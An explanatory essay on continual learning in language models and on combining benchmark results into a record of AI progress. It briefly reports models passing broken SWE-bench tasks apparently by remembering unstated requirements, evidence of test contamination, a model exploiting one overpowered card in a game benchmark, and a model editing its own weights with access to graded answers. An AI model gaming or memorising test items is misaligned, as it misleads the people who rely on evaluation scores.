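A language model loses what it learned from a document in its prompt when the conversation ends, whereas an employee remembers what she learned on each job and does the next one better. Singer listed this ability to improve from one task to the next among the things AI lacked in 2022, and by 2025 people who used language models every day were making the same complaint.

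### The complaint and some replies

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and its failure to improve bothered him most. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves, whereas he could only adjust a model's instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

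The comparison fits some jobs better than others. Written notes can't convey how to blow into a saxophone, but much of what a new employee learns, such as which table holds the current prices, can be written down in a sentence.

Patel also observed that models do learn within a session. After he rewrote the first few paragraphs of a shared essay, the model began making good suggestions for the next paragraph, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended. Summarising long sessions helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

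Ryan Greenblatt replied that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's own problems, but that nobody offered this as an easy-to-use feature. He thought that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that models can do the same, but judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He called these differences of degree, and thought that for most useful jobs something other than learning was holding the models back.

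*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, suggests that existing methods may be enough once developers combine them. A model would write notes, retrieve them and eventually train on them. The essay attributes the slow adoption of such combinations largely to cost and technical difficulty, but leaves open whether something more fundamental has to change. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

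### Where a model can keep its experience

Suppose a model answers questions about a company's database and discovers that the prices of electronics are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars. It can keep this discovery in several ways.

The simplest way to carry a discovery from one task to the next is to leave the full history in the context. Nothing gets lost, but the model has to find the discovery among thousands of lines of old queries, and the history eventually outgrows the context window. Written notes are much shorter, but anything the model leaves out of them is lost. For example, the model might write "electronics prices in cents", and the software would put this at the start of every later prompt.

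A retrieval system stores many short memories outside the context and fetches only those that seem relevant to the current question. For example, it fetches a memory about electronics prices if the question mentions electronics and prices. It may miss that memory if someone asks which department earns the most, because nothing in that question resembles the memory.

The last option is to change the model's weights. The discovery then takes up no space in the context, and this method might also capture skills that are hard to put into words. But updating a large model is expensive, especially if every customer needs a separate version, and it can damage what the model already knows.

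### Catastrophic forgetting

Networks that learn a new task often get much worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights shows how it happens. Its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and it has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). Now it has to learn that the answer for (1, 0) is 3. Since the second input is 0, gradient descent changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The new answer is right, but the model now gives 4 for (1, 1).

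The weights 3 and −1 would get both answers right. Training on the new example alone doesn't find them, because that example doesn't affect w₂. Alternating between the old and new examples does, which is why developers often mix old data into later training. This mixing becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows.

The damage occurs because both examples depend on w₁. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, forgetting is milder in larger networks, partly because different tasks push the weights in less conflicting directions. Broad initial training also helps. Developers now train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one. The essay adds that forgetting is often less complete than it looks, because the earlier layers still hold information about the old task and retraining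 the output layers can recover it.

Another remedy is to update only weights that the model hardly uses for what it already knows. In 2025, Jessy Lin and others added a large bank of memory slots to a network, which uses only a few of them for each input. When the network learned new facts, they updated only the slots it used unusually heavily for those facts. Its score on an older set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when training could change all the weights and 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights.

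### Moving a lesson from the context into the weights

In 2026, Idan Shenfeld and others proposed self-distillation as a method of continual learning. It uses models' ability to learn well from their context. For example, a user who has rewritten a paragraph might use it to help the model remember his style.

1. The model writes its own version of the paragraph without seeing his.
2. A copy of the same model sees his version in its context. For each token the first model wrote, the copy calculates which tokens it would have considered probable at that point.
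3. Gradient descent adjusts the first model's weights so that its probabilities move towards the copy's.
4. After enough examples, the model writes more like the copy even without his paragraph in the prompt.

The quantity that training reduces at each position is

L = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v and q(v) is the copy's. If the model gives "utilise" 70 per cent and "use" 30 per cent, while the copy has seen Patel's plainer prose and gives them 20 and 80 per cent, L is about 0.58. When training has moved the model to 30 and 70 per cent, L is about 0.03. Wherever the example makes no difference to the copy, L is zero and the weights get no push, which should limit forgetting.

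Shenfeld and others report that the method taught new tasks better than ordinary training on the same demonstrations and caused much less forgetting. One model also learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method trains into a model's weights what the model can already do with an example in its context, so it doesn't help a model that can't use the example.

Another approach is SEAL, by Adam Zweiger and others, in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). This might also help with the reversal curse, since the model can state a new fact in both directions before training on it.

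### Separating learning from ability

A score that rises with time isn't enough to show that a system is learning. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, models work for up to 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, and their average performance closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time in hours, S_max the level the curve approaches, t_mid the time at which it reaches half that level, and β its steepness. With the values for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.55, 0.8 and 0.93), performance rises from about 30 per cent after one hour to 51 per cent after 12. Some of this may be learning. But a system that learned nothing could also improve with time if it made many attempts and kept the best.

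*Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Berkeley, Wisconsin and the company Snorkel AI, deals with this by running each system twice. In one run it works through a sequence of related problems and keeps its history. In the other it meets every problem as if it were the first. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history delivers:

gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

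In one of the six domains, the model forecasts furniture sales 12 times, and a perfect forecast scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.432 without its history and 0.835 with it, so its gain was (0.835 − 0.432) / (1 − 0.432), or 71 per cent of the possible improvement. A stronger model that went from 0.8 to 0.85 would have a higher score but a gain of only 25 per cent.

The problems in each sequence share some hidden structure that the model could not have known beforehand, and experts checked that someone could learn it. The table shows Sonnet's average reward per problem, calculated from the published totals, when the context contains its full history.

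| Domain | Problems | What there is to learn | Without history | With history | Maximum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software repair | 19 | How two code libraries are organised | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits affect survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
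| Database questions | 40 | What obscure tables and columns mean | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Poker | 120 | How each opponent plays | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates of products and shops | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |

The average gain of 25.4 per cent was the highest of the 12 systems tested. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of that gain, and the other five domains average only 16 per cent. For each forecast, the model receives one year of sales from one of three shops and can no longer access the older files. A single year gives a poor estimate of growth, so a system that remembers earlier years has better data. The workspace also carries over, so the model can save old figures and even finished forecasting programs.

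Radio monitoring also depends mostly on remembering. A transmitter that is silent during one scan still counts, so a system can improve just by keeping a list of every transmitter it has detected. Poker and the disease studies require more inference. Each poker opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as calling every bet, which the player has to work out from the opponent's behaviour. The disease studies use different names and codes for the same traits. Sonnet's gains were smallest in these two domains, and its gain in poker was barely larger than the statistical uncertainty. The systems therefore seem to benefit much more from stored observations than from any general pattern they find in those observations.

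The average somewhat understates how much they learned, because some of the maximum scores are practically unattainable. A software repair earns full marks only if the model submits the correct patch in its first step, without looking at the code. A model that knew the library well but needed ten steps would score 0.775.

### Full histories and memory systems

The researchers conclude that keeping the full history works better than software built to manage memory. The table gives average percentage gains for the models they tested with more than one of these methods. Mem0 stores short memories and retrieves ten at each step, while ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem.

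| Model | Full history | Written notes | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | | |

The conclusion of *Continual Learning Bench* is too broad. No memory system beat the best full-history result, but Mem0 matched the full history when both used GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the full history. The averages on the benchmark's public leaderboard also differ from those in the paper. On the leaderboard, Mem0 scores 22.4 per cent with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.9 per cent for the full history. Claude Code, which summarises its history when it grows long, ties with Sonnet's full history at 24.1 per cent.

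More than half of the gap between Sonnet's two methods comes from poker. With notes, Sonnet won about 115 big blinds (the larger forced bet) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it treated every hand as the first. The opponent changes four times in the sequence, so following notes that were right about one opponent may have lost Sonnet money against the next. But in sales forecasting, Sonnet with notes had the highest score of any system.

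The baselines are another source of uncertainty, because the researchers ran each system only once without its history. Five of the systems use GPT-5.4, so without history they should perform about equally, apart from differences in their software. Yet their total baseline scores for software repair ranged from 8.1 to 10.0. Their gains in that domain ranged from −0.8 to 3.0, so chance variation in the baselines could account for much of the difference between those gains. The published margins of error don't include this variation.

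A full run with ACE cost about $63. Gemini 3 Flash with its full history cost less than $8 and gained 16.4 per cent, almost twice as much as ACE.

### False beliefs and hasty corrections

A system that learns from experience can also learn something false, or something that stops being true. Halfway through the database questions, the researchers added a new column of updated electronics prices and left the old one in place. A query learned before the change still ran without an error but returned outdated prices. The systems often held on to early mistakes even after receiving feedback that their answers were wrong.

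They also describe a model that revised its forecasts too easily. After its sales forecasts scored 0.945, it concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. When the next score was 0.936, it concluded that it had underestimated demand for the same product, and predicted growth from 321 a year to 580. Each score covers 75 predictions, so a change of 0.009 gives almost no information about one bed frame.

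In the disease studies, a model had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. Of these, 28 depended on traits that the current study hadn't recorded, though earlier studies had recorded some of those traits. The model treated the 28 groups as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same three survival rates, which scored almost nothing. It didn't use the relevant information in its notes, much as the models in the grid experiments failed to use a map that their internal states partly contained.

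To measure how well knowledge survives a change, the researchers divide each gain into "stability", which comes from the first problem after each change, and "plasticity", which comes from the rest. Some systems, including GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no stability. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because the calculation weights each part by its number of problems, and only five of the 120 poker hands count towards stability. One of those five is the opening hand, when there is no history to use.

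### Practice at a board game

The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* are short, with 12 to 120 problems, and Snorkel is still working on human results for some of the domains. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In late November 2026 the leaderboard listed the same 12 systems as the original paper, so it has no results for newer models.

Epoch AI has models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game. The models can take notes, and only their last plays count. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 plays, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert achieved. Choosing a good deck of cards can double the attainable score, but the models explored too little and kept returning to a few types of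 deck. They also repeated the same tactical mistakes. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round to a penalty called fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more explicit guide helped more.

Epoch then introduced a comparison like the one in *Continual Learning Bench*. It subtracts a model's best score in two plays without practice from its best score in two plays after eight practice plays. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that these differences were around zero or negative in July. By October, practice raised Claude Opus 5.5's best score by 5 objectives in one setting, and those of other leading models by 2 to 3. This is the clearest sign so far that models have become better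 at learning over repeated attempts, although Epoch describes the general improvement as modest.

GPT-6 Astra's scores are harder to interpret. It got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which Epoch has since banned. The best human player had used the same card, and finding such a trick is a legitimate result of practice. But Epoch wanted to measure whether players improve at the game as a whole, and this card let them skip most of it.

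An outside audit in July found that the models left contradictions in their notes and included many irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined to make the models reorganise their notes regularly, because it considers note-keeping part of the ability under test. Its scores therefore reflect how models perform with simple software and may understate what they could learn with better tools.

### Weights that change in use

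*Continual Learning Bench* hasn't yet tested any method that changes the weights, so it can't show whether such methods would do better than notes and histories. There is little other evidence. The Rio Times describes a preprint from November 2026 in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights directly, without any training. The model had access to graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could test an edit before submitting it. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight reported sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so gains didn't accumulate from one session to the next.

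Some companies already retrain models on feedback from their use. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own applications, collect data on how well it performs and retrain it automatically. Harvey and Rogo use the service to teach models the details of analysing contracts and valuing companies. This is close to the product that Greenblatt said was missing in 2025, and it gives some users a way to teach a model other than by rewriting its instructions. The article repeats the company's own description and includes no measurements. Harvey could test how much its model has learned by giving the original and retrained versions the same new contracts, and check what the retrained version has forgotten by asking both some general questions.

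## Combining test results into a record of progress

Models released years apart are harder to compare than two versions of one model, because few tests stay useful for that long. The best models reach the maximum score, the problems turn out to have faults, or the answers get into the training data. Changes in the harness also affect scores, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores from the same day show.

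### Two audits of a programming test

In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it was before the repair. It changes the code without seeing the tests that will check its work, and passes if all of them succeed. OpenAI published an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems and kept 500. AI companies then widely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

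By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). The most common fault was a test that required details the bug report didn't mention. For example, one test accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed.

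If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best models were within three points of that, so the slowdown was weak evidence that they had stopped improving.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem's description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the problems. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the details of a repair when given only the problem's identification code. This is convincing evidence of contamination, though it doesn't show how much the contamination raised the models' scores.

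OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. After a second audit, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and engineers found 249 in a separate review.

The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count, 200 tasks were broken and only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. To pass any of the others, the model must have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, unless the task was less broken than the reviewers thought. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and nobody can correct an old score just by subtracting them.

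### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if it exceeds it by 2, it is 88 per cent.

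The same formula can join two tests if at least one model has taken both. In the invented example below, the old test has a difficulty of 0, and the scores in brackets are predictions.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

B's score on the old test gives it an ability of 2. B scores 27 per cent on the new test, so that test must have a difficulty of 3. C scores 73 per cent on the new test and must therefore have an ability of 4. A and C are now on one scale, although they never took the same test.

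The comparison depends entirely on B. Suppose B had seen some of the old test in training and would otherwise have scored 73 per cent. Its true ability would then be 1, the new test's difficulty would be 2 and C's ability would be 3. B's contamination would have inflated the estimate for C, even though C never saw the old test. Such errors are smaller when many models have taken both tests, but they remain if most of those models had the same advantage.

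### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index is Epoch's own product, but Google DeepMind funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers helped to write it. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

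C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means scores rise quickly once a model's capability comes close to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The first version of ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For GPT-5, the exponent is 0.21 · (150 − 145.4) ≈ 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 per cent. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08. The first two rows of the table are Epoch's figures, and the other two follow from the formula.

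| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

An increase in capability from 140 to 150 raises the ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points, but an increase from 160 to 170 raises it by only about 4. This is how saturation appears in item response theory. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument that is precise only within a certain range.

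Epoch AI also reports that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A model's ECI must rise by about 13 points for its score to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and by about 35 points on WeirdML. At the recent rate, the best models would cross that range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML, and neither test alone could have covered the whole period since 2022.

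Small differences on the index mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of 144.6 has a 90 per cent interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps with the interval for o3, which is estimated at 147.1. A ten-point gain is also the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale only if scores on all the benchmarks follow this curve, and nothing outside the benchmarks confirms that they do.

More importantly, the index reduces everything to one number, so a model that is excellent at one thing may get a low ECI, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. The first two keep the benchmark difficulties from the general index and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, while the cybersecurity index also adds benchmarks. None of the three covers world models or learning during use. A rising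 ECI is therefore good evidence that models have improved at the kinds of problem in its benchmarks, many of which need long reasoning, but it can't show whether the other two criticisms from 2022 still hold.

### Difficulty measured in working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may take much less time, or more. METR fits a curve that can be written as

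p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of working time as the difficulty.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The two figures determine β:

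β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.58

The formula then gives a success rate of about 71 per cent for a one-hour task and about 43 per cent for an eight-hour task. So the model can be unreliable even on tasks much shorter than its horizon of almost five hours. If the curve holds for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would reach 95 per cent only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that a time horizon has a concrete meaning that an ECI of 150 lacks, but covers a narrower range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses both measures and takes the logarithm of the horizon so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

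Time horizons also depend on the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 on a revised set of tasks. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

The formula shows why the longest horizons are so uncertain. If a model completes 75 per cent of 16-hour tasks and the test has nothing longer, its 50 per cent horizon lies beyond the data. The formula gives a horizon of 48 hours if β is 1, but more than 100 hours if β is 0.58, as it is for Opus 4.5. Only results on longer tasks could show which is right, and these tasks are expensive to make because people have to complete them first.

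Horizons are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't complete tasks with many steps, since a five-hour programming job has many. They don't show why a model failed, for example, whether it planned poorly or lacked a fact. They are also little evidence of whether models learn from one job to the next, because each task is separate.

### Two abilities behind one planning score

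Item response theory can also test whether a single ability is enough to explain a set of results. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to ACPBench-Hard, which has eight types of question about planning problems and 130 questions of each type. They tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion weights. Each model answered both directly and with a chain of thought, and most also answered with a harness that let them keep notes in files.

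The team compared two ways of combining abilities. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. In a noncompensatory model, a question needs both, so the chances multiply:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − b₁)) · 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₂ − b₂))

Suppose a language model exceeds a question's difficulty by 2 on the first ability and falls short by 1 on the second. The noncompensatory formula gives a probability of 0.88 · 0.27, or about 24 per cent. The compensatory formula adds the differences to get +1, which gives a probability of 73 per cent.

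Huang and colleagues found that two noncompensatory abilities fitted the test results best, meaning that strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. Operational reasoning is the ability to judge whether an action is possible now and what it changes. Structural enumeration covers the whole space of possibilities, such as whether some fact could ever become true or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and those with a chain of thought did better on operational reasoning but hardly any better on structural enumeration.

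An experiment supports this division. Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9 per cent on questions about which facts are reachable when it used a chain of thought, and 70.0 per cent when its prompt included a complete and correct list of the reachable states. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4 per cent, mostly because the model described the problem wrongly or searched it incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar contrast in Blocksworld, where it followed a method reliably but often missed a shorter plan.

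The statistical case for exactly two abilities is weaker than it looks. One of the study's criteria, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises extra complexity:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of fitted values, n the sample size and L the likelihood of the data. Lower is better. The published figures are consistent only with n = 9, although dozens of combinations of model and method answered the questions. With n at 10 or more, the criterion would favour a single ability. A less strict criterion still prefers two. Predictions of answers left out of the fitting favour more than one ability but don't single out two, since their accuracy rises from 84.7 per cent with one ability to 86.1 with two and 86.3 with four. The experiment with the list is therefore better evidence for the distinction than the choice of statistical model.

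We also don't know whether the second ability stays flat in much larger models. Huang and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial systems, and they say different abilities might appear in larger models.

The study shows how much the answer format can affect a score. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, the models scored 63.0 per cent when they had to answer yes or no, but 2.8 per cent when they had to produce the answer themselves. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so 63.0 per cent is only slightly better than chance. A record that mixed the two formats could show a large improvement or decline even if the models had not changed.

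### Profiles of separate abilities

Other researchers decide in advance which abilities to measure. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and others use a theory of human cognitive abilities to divide general intelligence into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 points in total and GPT-5 scored 57. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at 0.

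These two numbers are more useful than the total for assessing the criticisms made in 2022. They show great progress in reasoning and none in retaining what a model has learned. But the zero depends on what counts as part of the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 25 per cent in *Continual Learning Bench* when the software kept its history. The profile has no separate score for world models, so the evidence about them is spread across other areas.

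Weighting the items equally is also a choice. A model could score 57 by being fairly good at everything or by being excellent at half the list, and an employer would have very different uses for these two kinds of model.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and others instead rate each question on 18 scales, by how much it requires abilities such as logical or spatial reasoning and various kinds of knowledge. A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Their method differs from the ECI mainly in judging difficulty from a question's content rather than from which models pass. They can therefore rate a new question before any model has tried it and predict which models will answer it correctly.

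This makes it easier to find out what a benchmark measures. For example, the ratings should show whether a supposed reasoning test mostly demands obscure knowledge. But their accuracy depends on the written criteria, and a question that seems to need spatial reasoning may have a shortcut that avoids it. Stronger evidence of a world model still comes from changing a model's internal state or testing its predictions about unfamiliar situations. The scales also describe single questions, so they can't measure improvement over a series of tasks.

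### When models pass a published list of failures

All these methods assume that passing a test is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), Kaj Sotala argues that this assumption can fail even when the test has no faults. He collected simple tasks that the models of the time got wrong, and wrote that he would not change his mind at all if later models passed every one of them.

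One was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a 3-by-3 grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made impossible moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest, but the shortest has 15 moves, which can be confirmed by adding up the distances between the pieces' starting places and their targets. In a story that Sotala wrote with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and later touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket.

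Sotala was sure that a little training would fix each of these failures. They mattered to him because models that had already learned so much should have managed the tasks without special training. Fixing the listed failures would leave that weakness in place, and it would show up elsewhere.

Some invented probabilities show when the argument works. Suppose a new model is equally likely to generalise well or badly, and a model that generalises well passes the list 95 per cent of the time. If a model that generalises badly has trained on the list, it might pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability of good generalisation only from 50 to 51 per cent. If a model that generalises badly hasn't trained on the list or anything similar, it might pass only 20 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the probability to 83 per cent.

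So Sotala is right about a list that developers have trained on, but "zero evidence" doesn't fit every later success. A reader of his post reported that OpenAI's o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program. OpenAI released o3 in the same month that readers were discussing the post, which left hardly any time to train on it. The program helped o3, but Claude could also write one once Sotala had asked it how to solve such puzzles in general. He had complained that models knew the right method but didn't apply it unless someone prompted them to think about it, and in this case o3 applied it without that prompt.

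Sotala also said he would change his mind if scaling started improving generalisation at its earlier rate again. He first gave a 70 per cent probability to reasoning models not changing the overall picture, then cut it to 30 per cent at most after readers' comments. The ECI's faster growth since 2024 is only weak evidence against him, because he expected benchmark scores to keep rising. Success on tasks that developers could not have prepared for is stronger evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse when obfuscation hid the names in new planning problems, which counts against him. So does GPT-6 Astra's success in unpublished games, though Astra may have practised on similar ones.

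His post also mentions ten problems that another forum user had written about two years earlier and kept private. DeepSeek's model solved two of them and o3-mini solved three. If nobody has published them since, giving them to a model from late 2026 would be a better test of generalisation than another attempt at the sliding puzzle.
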